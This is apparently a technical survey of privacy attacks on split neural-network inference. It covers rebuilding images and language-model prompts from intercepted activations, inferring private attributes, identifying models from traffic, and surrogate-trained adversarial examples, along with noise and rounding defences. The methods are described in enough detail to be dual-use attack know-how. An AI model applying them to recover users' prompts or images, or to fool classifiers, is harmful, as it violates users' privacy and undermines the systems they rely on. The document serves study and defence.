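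Take a network that separates cats from dogs. In an early layer, a hundred cat photographs produce a hundred very different activations, because the cats differ in colour, pose and background. If a late layer gave the same activation for all of them, the attacker would learn "cat" and nothing else. Real networks fall in between. Liu and colleagues measure the spread with the intra-class mean-squared radius:

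R² = average of ‖z − μ‖² over the images of one class

Here z is an image's activation and μ is the average activation for its class. To find the zone, they calculate R² at each candidate layer, average it over classes and divide by the number of values in the activation. They then look for the largest percentage drop from one candidate to the next. They need a batch of labelled images to do this, but they don't need to run an attack.

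On IR-152, the method picked the step from block 48 to block 49, where the attack broke down and its squared error tripled from 0.018 to 0.055. On VGG19, a plain chain of convolutions, the method matched the attack results less closely. The attack results changed between depths 17 and 26 and between 39 and 43 (the numbering runs to at least 52), while the method, using the radius, picked 26 to 30 and 30 to 39. Across their networks, Liu and colleagues report over four times more reconstruction error at the recommended cut than at shallow cuts.

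A fourfold increase in mean squared error lowers the PSNR of the attacker's reconstruction by 6 decibels. Whether that protects the image depends on how good the reconstruction was to begin with. At block 49 of IR-152, the reconstruction's SSIM was still 0.53, well above the 0.3 that He and colleagues treated as the limit of recognisability. VGG19 protected the image better, with an SSIM of 0.25 at depth 39.

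The depth of this zone also depends on the data. With handwritten characters, VGG19 kept enough detail for good reconstructions until around depth 43, because the images are simple and mostly blank. With faces, the change came earlier, and reconstructions from deeper cuts converged on one representative frontal face per class. Each class in a face recogniser is a person, so that face still shows what the user looks like.

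Training can strengthen the effect. Liu and colleagues trained IR-152 on softened labels, which give the correct class 70% of the weight and divide the rest among the other classes. At block 50, the attack's error rose from 0.057 to 0.076, and the classifier lost no accuracy. At block 25, before the zone, the same training slightly improved the attacker's reconstructions.

### How firm is the case for this cut?

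Liu and colleagues support their recommendation with an argument from entropy. For a deterministic network, the attacker's remaining uncertainty is H(X|Z) = H(X) − H(Z). Nobody can easily measure H(Z) for thousands of numbers, so they replace it with something at least as large, which gives a minimum for the uncertainty. Among all distributions with a given spread, the bell-shaped Gaussian has the highest entropy, so its entropy can serve as the replacement:

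- feature-level: (d/2) · ln(2πe · σ²)
- decision-level: (D/2) · ln(2πe · R²/D) + H(Y)

Here d and D are the number of values in each activation, σ² is the average variance over all images, and H(Y) is the entropy of the class label. Both amounts also need a correction for the limited precision of stored numbers. The second amount is typically lower, and the minimum uncertainty higher, because R² leaves out differences between classes and the decision-level activation is usually smaller.

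A higher minimum doesn't necessarily mean higher uncertainty. If the minimum rises from −5,000 bits to −500, neither number rules anything out, because uncertainty is never negative. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound "may become vacuous in absolute value" and say they rely on how it changes between layers. But the difference between two upper limits on entropy need not equal the difference between the entropies. The inequality guarantees that the later cut is no worse, and only the attacks indicate how much better it is.

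Another weakness of the radius is that it depends on scale. If a layer multiplied every value by 0.1, R² would fall by 99%, yet an attacker could recover the original values by multiplying by ten. Dividing R² by the number of values doesn't fix this. A sharp drop in R² is therefore a good reason to test a cut with a strong attack, but it can't replace the test.

Liu and colleagues tried stronger attacks and report that decision-level activations had 66% higher resistance on average. That figure matches a comparison on IR-152, where the improvements to the attack added 0.64 decibels at block 50 and about 1.9 at block 40. The attacker therefore gained roughly a third as much at the later cut, which does not mean that the rebuilt images were 66% worse. These attacks enriched the activations and added attention layers to the inversion network, but they did not use a pretrained image generator.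 Ren and colleagues used one to rebuild images from the last stage of ResNet-50, and a classifier labelled 37% of them correctly.

The other objection to a deep cut is the load it puts on the device. Cutting IR-152 at block 49 leaves 78% of the parameters on the device and little more than two blocks and the classifier on the server. The device's share takes 16 milliseconds per picture on a desktop processor, compared with 2.7 for VGG19 cut at depth 30, and uses five times as much energy. The device then transmits 32 KB, more than the 12 KB of the uncompressed 64-by-64 picture. A device that can do all this could probably run the whole network and expose nothing, unless the provider wants to keep the last layers secret.

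By comparison, with VGG19 cut at depth 30, the device holds only 2.5% of the parameters, but it would perform nearly 60% of the operations for a picture this small, going by the network's standard layer sizes. The shares differ because most of VGG19's parameters are in the fully connected layers at the end, which need little arithmetic. The largest rise in error comes only at depth 39, where the device would perform about 84% of the operations.

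### What survives when the pixels do not

An attacker may not need to reconstruct a photograph to learn whether it shows a particular person, because they can train a classifier to predict this directly from the activations. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) calls this property inference, and others call it attribute inference.

*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) named the problem of overlearning, in which a network trained for a simple task also learns to recognise things the task does not require. In its experiments, the attacker has a set of labelled examples, such as faces marked with race, and can query the device's part of the network. The attacker runs the examples through that part, trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the resulting activations, and applies the classifier to a victim's activation.

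The attack targeted the last hidden layer, just before the final scores, which has only 64 numbers in the face and scene classifiers. "Best guess" in the table is the accuracy of always naming the most common answer.

| What the network learned to do | What the attacker inferred | Best guess | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell gender from a face (UTKFace) | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Tell gender from a face (FaceScrub) | Which of 500 people it was | 1.4% | 33.7% |
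| Tell indoor from outdoor scenes | Which of 365 kinds of place it was | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Recognise a person from a head crop | Whether two heads came from the same photograph | 68.5% | 88.0% |

A gender classifier's 64 numbers were enough to identify the right celebrity out of 500 a third of the time.

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that some attributes are easy to guess from population frequencies, so a test should measure only what the activation adds. Song and Shmatikov's best-guess column mostly accounts for this. The server also learns the network's legitimate answer, and knowing someone's gender makes it easier to guess who they are. But each person in the collection has one recorded gender, so the answer could at most double the best guess, to 2.8%. The other 31 percentage points came from information the task did not need.

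Removing an attribute from the training data didn't help either. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then tested them on faces of four races. The attacker inferred race correctly 61% to 62% of the time, almost the same as before. One explanation is that a network learns general facial features early in training because they are useful for nearly any face task. The early layers of a gender classifier and an identity classifier were very similar, and on FaceScrub the late layers were too.

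These experiments used small networks and 50-by-50-pixel faces, and the attacker had a labelled set half the size of the training set. That is a lot of data for an attacker to have, though labelled faces are not hard to find. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy in collaborative machine learning, still lists the attack as a threat wherever clients compute activations locally and a server classifies them.

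Better reconstruction attacks now make a labelled set unnecessary in some cases. Perera and colleagues ran ordinary vision models on their rebuilt pictures and compared the results with the same models' results on the originals. For object outlines, the mean average precision was between 64.5% and 69.1% across their five networks, where 100% is perfect agreement. An attacker could therefore analyse a rebuilt picture years later, using models that did not exist when the user sent the activation. The results would reflect any details that the generator had invented, so this works better for detecting a person in a room than for identifying them.

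The table orders results by the depth of the cut, from the first convolutions to the final scores (logits). The SSIM values come from different datasets and attackers, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Where the cut falls | Network | What the attacker recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early convolutions | IR-152, block 3 | Nearly a copy of the picture (SSIM 0.98) | Liu and colleagues |
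| Early convolutions | RepVGG-A0, block 5 | Fine detail, down to small knobs | Dong and colleagues |
| Middle, plain chain | VGG19, depth 26 | A degraded picture (SSIM 0.56) | Liu and colleagues |
| Middle to late, residual | IR-152, blocks 25 to 48 | A good picture, no worse with depth (SSIM 0.78) | Liu and colleagues |
| Late, residual | ResNet-50, after 42 convolutions | A recognisable picture | Dong and colleagues |
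| Last blocks, residual | IR-152, blocks 49 to 51 | A poor picture (SSIM 0.52 to 0.53) | Liu and colleagues |
| Late, plain chain | VGG19, depth 39 onwards | Little of the individual picture (SSIM 0.25 to 0.27); for faces, a typical face of the class | Liu and colleagues |
| Patch tokens, trained on labels | ViT-B/16, cuts 1 to 11 | A fairly good picture (average SSIM 0.70) | Leggio and colleagues |
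| Patch tokens, trained to fill in patches | MAE-B/16 | A picture of almost constant quality at every depth | Leggio and colleagues |
| Last hidden layer | Small gender classifiers | Race (62%) and identity among 500 people (34%) | Song and Shmatikov |
| Final logits | RepVGG-A0 | The network's answer and the picture's main colour | Dong and colleagues |
| Final output | IR-152 | The network's answer and almost nothing of the picture (SSIM 0.28) | Liu and colleagues |

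## Can a prompt be recovered from a language model's hidden states?

Text is easier to recover than images because a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list. Llama-3's list has about 128,000 entries, each with its own vector of 4,096 numbers.

When the toy layer that adds its two inputs gave 3, the attacker needed a prior to choose between the possible inputs. Now suppose the input must be one of three words, whose vectors are (2, 1), (0, 5) and (1, 1). The layer outputs 3, 5 and 2 for these words, so an output of 3 can only come from the first. The layer still loses information about arbitrary inputs, but the attacker can recover the word exactly without a prior.

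In a real model, each transformer block also mixes information between tokens, in a step called attention. However, the model keeps one vector per token throughout, and in the usual kind of language model (called causal, or decoder-only), attention at each position uses only the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The first vector therefore depends only on the first token, the second on the first two, and so on.

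This lets an attacker work through the prompt from left to right. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^102 possible prompts of 20 tokens, far too many to try, but testing every token at each position in turn takes at most 20 × 128,000, or 2.56 million, trials. The method works only if the wrong tokens produce different vectors from the right one.

### Do different prompts always give different states?

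Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that they almost always do. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem concerns the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and it holds with probability one under these assumptions:

- The model is a causal transformer with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
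- Its operations are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The common GELU function qualifies, while ReLU, which has a kink at zero, does not.
- The starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof is based on the squared distance between the final states of two different prompts, as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. It is not zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that copy the first token on which the prompts differ into the last position. The two prompts therefore produce the same final state only for weights in a set with no volume, and randomly initialized weights have zero probability of being in that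 set. A training step can't move a region with volume into such a set, so the probability stays zero during training. Since the number of possible prompts is finite, the result holds for all pairs together.

The theorem also applies to earlier layers. The model computes the last state from the full set of states at any earlier layer, so that set must identify the prompt too. In terms of the data processing inequality, H(X|Z) is zero at every cut. Running more layers on the device can make the prompt harder to compute from the activation, but in exact arithmetic it removes no information about the prompt.

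This seems to conflict with the fact that individual layers map many inputs to one output. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that both can be true because transformers are invertible over the token sequences they actually receive, but not over arbitrary vectors of numbers. The distinction matters for most of the attacks below, because they search through arbitrary vectors.

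Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none closer than 0.000001, their threshold for a collision. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. This increase doesn't prove that deeper states are easier to tell apart, since distance depends on scale and the states may also be getting larger. The team then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B.

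### Recovering the prompt one token at a time

The SipIt attack uses the theorem to recover the prompt. The attacker needs the weights of f1, the index of the cut layer and the hidden-state vector at every position.

1. Pick a candidate for the first token, run it through f1 and compare the result with the first observed vector.
2. If they match within a small tolerance, accept the token. Otherwise, try another.
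3. Add the accepted token to the recovered text and repeat for the next position.

SipIt uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. The gradients indicate how the input vector would have to change to reduce the mismatch, and SipIt starts with tokens in that direction. On GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. Some of these prompts were random strings of tokens, so the attack did not depend on the text making sense. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour for each prompt.

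SipIt also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. On Llama this took about nine minutes per prompt, and the attack tried only 0.21% of the vocabulary for each token. The running time rose only slightly with the depth of the cut. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that checking a token takes more computation at a deep layer but that the richer states there shorten the search.

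### Why unique states do not guarantee recovery

The theorem guarantees only that the distance between two prompts' states is above zero, so it may be too small to measure. Nikolaou and colleagues show that SipIt still works on noisy states if the error in each observed vector is smaller than Δ/2, where Δ is the smallest distance between the states of any two possible next tokens after a given beginning of the prompt. In the three-word example, the activations are 2, 3 and 5, so Δ is 1. If noise turns a true activation of 3 into 2.6, the attacker still picks the right word, but at 2.4 they pick the wrong one.

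This is a worst-case limit, and random noise usually interferes with recovery much less. An attacker who picks the closest match makes a mistake only if the noise pushes the vector towards a wrong candidate. Random noise spreads over all 4,096 numbers in the vector, so on average only about one sixty-fourth of its length points in any particular direction.

The test on 4-bit weights provides little evidence about noise in the activation itself. Rounding the weights changes the model, but an attacker who runs the same rounded model gets the same states as the victim. Rounding the transmitted activation, however, discards digits that the attacker never sees.

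Rounding also limits what a single vector can reveal. A Llama-3-8B vector stored at 16 bits per number holds 65,536 bits, while identifying one token out of 128,000 takes about 17. For prompts longer than roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must produce the same vector. Partitioned inference is much more exposed, because the device sends a separate vector for every token, and each vector can hold thousands of times more bits than an attacker needs to identify that token.

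An observer sometimes sees only one vector. While a model writes its answer, the device normally sends only the newest token's vector, because the server has stored its earlier results. That vector identifies the whole prompt in principle, but SipIt can't recover the prompt from it, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. Current attempts try to recover the prompt's meaning instead. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a small network that converts one final state of Llama 3.2 1B into 48 vectors, which replace word vectors in a text model. The attackers train the network on data they make by running public prompts through the public model.

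### Optimising the whole prompt at once

SipIt tests real tokens one position at a time. The alternative is to adjust the input vectors freely, as He and colleagues' image attack adjusted pixels, and convert them to tokens at the end.

Early attempts to recover prompts from activations failed on large models. One 2020 attack gave every token in the vocabulary a score, turned the scores into a weighted average of token vectors, and adjusted the scores until the resulting activation matched the observed one. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025), Qu, Zhou and colleagues found that this attack recovered 0.4% of tokens after four layers of Llama-7B and none after eight. The step that converts scores into weights made the gradients almost zero, so the search could not make progress.

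Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, removed the scores. Their attack, ActInv, starts from the vectors of random tokens and adjusts all positions together for 2,000 steps to reduce the angle between the resulting activation and the observed one. It then replaces each adjusted vector with the nearest one in the lookup table.

The attack was tested on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of Falcon3, each cut after the first five blocks. The prompts were general questions averaging 36 tokens and medical consultations averaging 112. Precision, the share of rebuilt tokens that were correct, was between 95.7% and 100%. Recall, the share of the original tokens that the attack recovered, was between 92.1% and 99.9%.

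Fan and Wang tested ActInv and earlier attacks on Qwen3-8B, scoring each by the average of precision and recall. ActInv scored 99.5%, an attack by Qu and colleagues scored 98.5%, and a trained attack by Luo and colleagues, which doesn't need the model's weights, scored 43.1%. ActInv took about seven minutes per prompt. It matched SipIt's accuracy in a sixth of the time, but only on prompts cut to a tenth of their length, around four tokens. Fan and Wang argue that SipIt falls further behind on longer prompts because it reruns the model on all the recovered text for every trial. An attacker could avoid most of that recomputation by storing earlier results, as ordinary text generation does.

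They also argue that, under ideal conditions, injectivity should guarantee perfect recovery once the activations match. This doesn't follow, because the theorem covers only token sequences, and ActInv searches among arbitrary vectors. A wrong vector could produce a matching activation and lie closer to the wrong token. This rarely happened at five blocks.

They argue that the attack succeeds because a small mismatch in the activation leads to only a small error in the input. For each layer, they calculate how much an error in its output grows when traced back to its input, and they find that the nonlinear functions inside each block barely enlarge it. To test this, they removed layers one at a time and predicted that removing a layer that enlarges errors would help the attacker. As they describe the test, the correlations they report, from −0.59 to −0.81, have the opposite sign to the one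 they predicted. The attack clearly works, but their explanation for its success is unproven.

### Do deeper cuts protect a prompt?

Fan and Wang zeroed half of the values in Qwen3-0.6B's activation to make differences between cuts visible. ActInv's precision on the general questions was then 99.8% with the cut after two blocks and 77.7% with the cut after seven. So a deeper cut makes the search harder, at least for this method.

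Qu and colleagues tested much deeper cuts. They considered several strangers who each run part of a model, with the attacker last in the chain, and found that simple optimisation settled on meaningless vectors far from any real token. Their attack makes two changes:

- During the optimisation, a penalty pulls each vector towards the nearest real token's vector.
- Afterwards, the attacker goes through the prompt from left to right. At each position they list the ten tokens nearest to the optimised vector and the ten that a small language model considers most likely to come next. They run each candidate through the preceding layers and keep the one whose activation matches best.

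The attack recovered 88.4% of tokens in the right positions on airline reviews, with Llama-65B cut after 60 of its 80 layers. The best earlier method recovered 22.8%, and the attack without either change recovered 38.5%. That last version resembles ActInv, which suggests that ActInv's near-perfect results depend on its shallow cut, although the two papers used different models and settings.

With five participants, the attacker recovered 93.2% of tokens after 16 layers and 87.5% after 64, so the 48 extra layers reduced recovery by only 5.7 percentage points.

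The remaining errors can affect important details. After 60 layers, the attack recovered only 66% of names and other key terms in full. This is about what one would expect from 88.4% accuracy per token, since a three-token name would then be fully correct 69% of the time. In one published example, the attack changed flight JP650 to pp250 and 28 August to 8 August, but recovered nearly everything after the opening lines correctly.

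Dong and colleagues, in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, use different methods for shallow and deep cuts. For shallow cuts, they adjust the input vectors directly, much as ActInv does. At layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, this method's gradients reached about 10^12, which made the search unstable. For deeper cuts, they therefore build each input vector as a mixture of fixed basis vectors calculated from the lookup table, and adjust only the mixing amounts, within a limited range. This keeps the gradients manageable and requires about 4,000 adjustable numbers per token, instead of the 128,000 scores in the 2020 attack.

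The table shows their results for a 32-layer model on 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. F1 combines precision and recall into one score out of 100.

| Cut after layer | Method | Tokens recovered (F1) | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | Direct | 87.9 | 6.1% |
| 8 | Basis | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| 16 | Basis | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | Basis | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 | Basis | 56.0 | 4.0% |

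The F1 score was higher at layer 24 than at layer 16, so the scores partly measure how well the search worked at each layer, as with the image attacks.

Tuning the attack made a large difference on long prompts. At layer 16 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a slower search and an angle-based comparison, Dong and colleagues reached an F1 of 97.9 on the longest prompts from a mental-health collection. They recovered their longest example, a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens, with an F1 of 86.88. The mistakes were often near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". The attack also worked halfway through a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but it took seven times as long and needed ten times as much memory as on the 8-billion-parameter model.

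### Can the attacker tell whether the text is right?

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, attacked the last layer of GPT-2 Small with ten-token prompts. Their method optimises one position at a time, then tests the nearest real tokens and accepts the first that reproduces the observed state. Testing up to 2,000 tokens per position recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. Doubling the number of optimisation steps and testing up to 10,000 tokens, a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, raised this to 97.5%. SipIt recovered all 100 prompts used to compare the methods and was about 47 times faster than their most accurate version. The low scores at Dong and colleagues' last layer therefore don't show that a final layer protects a prompt, although GPT-2 Small is a far smaller model.

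The most useful finding is that the attacker can check the recovered prompt. When every token was right, rerunning the recovered text reproduced the observed states with a total error of around 10^-11. After one wrong token, the error jumped, and by the end of the prompt it was about ten orders of magnitude larger. Such a match was only weak evidence for images, but for text the theorem rules out an exact match from a different prompt. An attacker who has the weights and undisturbed states therefore knows whether the recovery succeeded and, if not, where it first went wrong.

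Słowikowski and Majewski also found that most errors involved common words and punctuation, whose vectors are close together in the lookup table. They conclude that names, numbers and technical terms leak most easily. However, they counted errors without dividing by how often each token appeared, so a word like "the" would rank high partly because it is common.

### Attacking without the exact weights

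In the attacks described so far, the attacker runs f1 and so needs its weights. Dong and colleagues also studied an attacker who doesn't have the weights but can submit prompts and collect the resulting hidden states, such as an outside auditor who has been given this access.

This attacker first checks whether the model derives from a known open one. For each open model, they train an autoencoder to compress and restore that model's states. The autoencoder restores another model's states poorly unless the two models are related. By combining three autoencoders, the attacker could almost perfectly sort models derived from Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 into their families.

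Knowing the target's model family helped less than expected. Dong and colleagues tuned a copy of Llama-3 to imitate the target's states and ran their basis method on the copy, but the F1 score never rose above about 43. The target's extra training had changed its states and token vectors enough to make the search inaccurate.

In their other approach, the attacker collects pairs of prompts and hidden states, then trains T5, a model designed for tasks such as translation, to turn the states back into text. On short prompts similar to its training data, T5 recovered 61.4% exactly, more than the attacks that used the target model's weights.

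The translator's accuracy depends heavily on that similarity. With Llama-3.3-70B as the target and about 9,500 general prompts for training, it reached an F1 of 90.8 on mental-health prompts but only 60.4 on coding prompts. Its mistakes are also harder to spot than those of the optimisation attacks, which leave obvious errors such as stray Russian or Korean words. The translator writes fluent text and may leave out whole sentences with no sign of the omission. An attacker without the weights can't run the exact check described above.

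Users often adapt an open model to their own data, which gives them private weights. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of trained adjustments. Qu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the original model but not the adjustments in earlier layers. Their attack first assumes the adjustments are zero, recovers a guess at the prompt, uses that guess to estimate the adjustments, and repeats. It recovered 85.4% of tokens on Guanaco-65B, a chat model adapted with LoRA.

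Some designs try to protect both the prompt and the answer by keeping the first and last layers on the user's machine. The server runs only the middle layers, but it still sees the states going in and coming out. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, showed how the server can use these states to attack both the prompt and the answer, even after the user has fine-tuned the model. The server gets a rough version of the answer by running the outgoing states through the original model's last layers, and a rough version of the prompt by training a small network on 50 similar examples. It then refines both by optimisation, in short stretches from left to right, because earlier states don't depend on later tokens. Across three models and three kinds of text, a score combining prompt and answer recovery ranged from 0.80 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

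### What the attacker needs, and who has it

All of these attacks require states from a known layer. A server knows this automatically, because it knows which layers it runs itself.

| Attack | Weights of the layers before the cut | Other needs | Cuts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SipIt (Nikolaou and colleagues) | Yes | States for every position | All layers of GPT-2 Small |
| ActInv (Fan and Wang) | Yes | None | After 2 to 7 blocks |
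| Constrained optimisation (Qu and colleagues) | Yes, or the original model's if the user added LoRA | A small language model | Up to 64 of 80 layers |
| Basis method (Dong and colleagues) | Yes | None | Layers 8 to 32 |
| Translator (Dong and colleagues) | No | Many prompts like the victim's, with their states | Middle layer |
| Two-ended attack (Gu and colleagues) | The version before fine-tuning | About 50 similar examples | User keeps the first and last layers |

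The weights are the hardest requirement to meet, but the most likely attackers already have them. Qu and colleagues point out that people who pool their computers need a model that every participant is allowed to hold, which in practice means an open one. Dong and colleagues add that a Petals server needs access to the whole model to choose which layers to run. A company that runs a private model also has the weights, because it supplied the device's layers, so keeping the model secret doesn't protect users from the company. Secrecy does help against an outsider who intercepts the traffic, because without the weights the outsider would need to collect matching prompts and states.

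### Do noise and rounding help?

Dong and colleagues tested four simple defences against their translator. The device applied each one at or before layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. They measured the damage to the model with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. They measured the attack's success by how similar the recovered text was in meaning to the original, on a scale where 100 is identical.

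| Defence | Effect on the model | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Round the weights to 8 or 4 bits | Slight loss at 4 bits | Almost none |
| Zero a random 10% to 80% of the activation (dropout) | Close to guessing at 70% or more | Similarity still above 70 |
| Add Gaussian noise to the token vectors | Below 40% at a strength of 0.01, and guessing at 0.05 | Almost none at 0.01, but blocked at 0.05 |
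| Add Laplace noise to the activation, for differential privacy | Mild loss at weak settings | No weaker at those settings |

The dropout result is less alarming than it looks, because a similarity score just above 70 may mean that the attacker learned little more than the topic. In the same paper, text that shared no tokens with the original still scored 44 for similarity, and one reconstruction with an F1 of 30 scored 77.

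None of the four defenses blocked the translator while leaving the model useful. But even the weakest setting of Laplace noise stopped the basis method, so noise can force an attacker to train on examples instead of searching with the model's weights.

Qu and colleagues' search still recovered 79.5% of tokens after they added Gaussian noise of strength 1 to each transmitted activation, even though the noise sharply reduced the quality of the model's own text. Rounding the activations to 4 bits made the search significantly less accurate but also badly damaged the text.

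Trained attacks have since become better at recovering text from states that a device deliberately disguises. Huang, Hong and Wei (2026), in *DeepInvert*, trained an attack on disguised states they made from known text and on intercepted states whose text they did not know. Against ObfusLM, a defence that shuffles the vocabulary and blends the vectors of similar tokens, it recovered 73.5% of tokens on a sentiment task, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier trained attack and 16.4% for Dong and colleagues' basis method. Fan and Wang propose a defence called PriPert, which disturbs the states in the directions that most mislead the attacker instead of adding random noise.

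## What do intercepted activations reveal about the model, and how does that help an attacker?

An activation depends on the weights of f1 as well as on the input, so it carries information about the model. That matters to a provider who splits a network to keep it secret. It also matters to anyone who relies on the network's answers, because an attacker who understands a model can make it give wrong ones. An attacker who intercepts activations on a link often knows less than the server does, because they don't know which network produced the activations or where its owner cut it.

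### Working out which model it is

The length of an intercepted message narrows down which model is running and where it was cut. *AdVAR-DNN* (Yousefi, Mounesan and Debroy, 2025) considers three common image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and MobileNet, with four possible cuts in each. AlexNet's layer 3 is the only one of these twelve layers that outputs 139,968 numbers. VGG19's layer 12 and MobileNet's layer 20 both output 401,408, but VGG19 arranges them as 512 maps of 28 by 28 and MobileNet as 128 maps of 56 by 56.

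Devices usually flatten these maps into one long list before sending them, which hides the arrangement. *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* gives a way to recover it. Neighbouring values in a map tend to rise and fall together, and the value directly below a given one comes one map-width later in the list. The attacker collects many activations, calculates how strongly each position varies with every other, and finds the width from the interval at which the pattern repeats. With 512 activations, the estimate was right for every network and cut in the test, while very small batches gave a noisier pattern. If the maps are square, dividing the length of the list by the width squared gives the number of maps, as in 401,408 / 28² = 512.

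Shape can't separate layers whose outputs have the same shape. Yousefi and colleagues took two such layers from VGG19 (16 and 20) and two from MobileNet (40 and 63), all with 512 maps of 14 by 14. They divided the activations into groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points together, and measured the separation with the silhouette score. For each point, let p be its average distance to the other points in its group and q its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The point's score is

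(q − p) / max(p, q)

and the overall score is the average over all points. A score near 1 means tight groups that lie far apart, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. A point that is eight times as far from the other group as from its own scores 0.875.

The score was 0.881 between VGG19 and MobileNet, 0.763 between the two VGG19 layers, and 0.875 between the two MobileNet layers. Yousefi and colleagues conclude that an attacker can identify both the model and the cut layer from activations alone.

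Yousefi and colleagues may well be right, but their test was small and indirect. It covered four layers of two models, while a real attacker would face many more candidates. The silhouette score also measures how far apart the groups are, not whether each group holds one model's activations. In the first comparison, one group was much larger than the other, which they read as a sign that one model's activations cluster more tightly. But k-means could also have split off a few unusual activations and left both models mixed in the large group. The share of activations that landed in the right group would have settled this. The MobileNet comparison was probably easy, too. Judging by the layers' names, layer 40's output comes straight from a convolution and can be negative, while layer 63's has passed through a ReLU, so an attacker could tell them apart by checking for negative values.

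Dong and colleagues' autoencoder test on language models is better evidence that activations can identify a model, because they checked whether each model was placed in the right family.

Yousefi and colleagues also grouped the activations by what the pictures showed, and the silhouette score fell to 0.24 for VGG19 and 0.25 for MobileNet. These low scores mean only that the classes don't form obvious clumps at these layers. The rest of the network works out the class from the same activations, so an attacker's trained classifier could too.

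### What a name is worth

If the network is public, the attacker can download its weights and run the white-box reconstruction attacks. The architecture is useful even without the weights. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) recovered a network's layer structure from the memory traffic of the GPU running it, and this knowledge improved the success rate of attacks that trick the network by 50.4%.

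Many owners fine-tune a public model, so an attacker who has only the public version has slightly wrong weights. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, measured how much this hinders the attacker. They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-2 on 128 short passages each, cut them after the sixth of their twelve layers, and tried to recover other 32-token passages from the activations. An attacker with only the public weights recovered 94.2% of the tokens, and one with the exact fine-tuned weights recovered 94.8%. The share of passages recovered without error differed more, at 13.7% with the public weights and 20.2% with the exact ones.

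In this case, identifying the base model gave the attacker nearly everything. Training on 128 short passages probably changed the weights very little. Dong and colleagues' much poorer results against a Llama-3 derivative suggest that knowing the base model helps less as a model's weights move further from it.

### Training an imitation

An attacker who wants the model to make mistakes can use an adversarial example, an input with small changes chosen to produce a wrong answer. These are easy to find with the model's weights, because the attacker can use gradients to work out which pixel changes move the answer away from the correct class. If the weights aren't available, the attacker can train a surrogate model, make adversarial images for it, and try them on the victim. The images often work on both models, since networks trained for the same task tend to rely on similar features.

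An attacker normally trains a surrogate on the victim's outputs, which for a ten-class classifier are at most ten numbers per image. An intercepted activation adds thousands more from the victim's intermediate layers, so the attacker can train the surrogate's early layers on them directly instead of only through the final output.

*Exploiting Edge Features* compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10. The surrogate was a VGG16 network trained from scratch on 5,000 images that the victims had not trained on. The victims were another VGG16, a ResNet56 and a MobileNetV2. The surrogate's layers seldom have the same shape as the victim's, so the method inserts a small adapter that converts the surrogate's activation to the victim's shape and back again. Training then minimises

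0.5 · ‖f1(x) − g1(x)‖² + 0.5 · (difference between the outputs)

where g1 is the first part of the surrogate, including half of the adapter. An attacker who can't see the victim's outputs trains on the true label of each image instead.

The table gives success rates for GFCS, an attack that uses the surrogate to generate candidate changes to an image and tests them with up to 100 queries to the victim. The changes were small, typically about 5 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value.

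| What the surrogate learned from | MobileNetV2 | ResNet56 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 73.9% | 67.4% | 65.6% |
| Victim's output scores | 70.7% | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| True labels and activations | 87.0% | 95.7% | 88.2% |
| Output scores and activations | 89.1% | 96.7% | 89.2% |

For this attacker, a surrogate trained on the victim's output scores did no better than one trained on ordinary labels. Activations added between 13 and 28 percentage points. They also helped when the attacker made no queries. In one such test, the attacker used only the surrogate's gradients and changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels. This fooled the victim 96% of the time with activations and 61% without.

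The attacker doesn't know how deep the victim's cut is, so they have to guess which surrogate layer should imitate the activation. When the cut was deep and the chosen surrogate layer was very shallow, the attack did worse than it did without activations. But the attacker can train several surrogates on the same activations and keep the one that classifies ordinary images best, because accuracy and attack success rose together.

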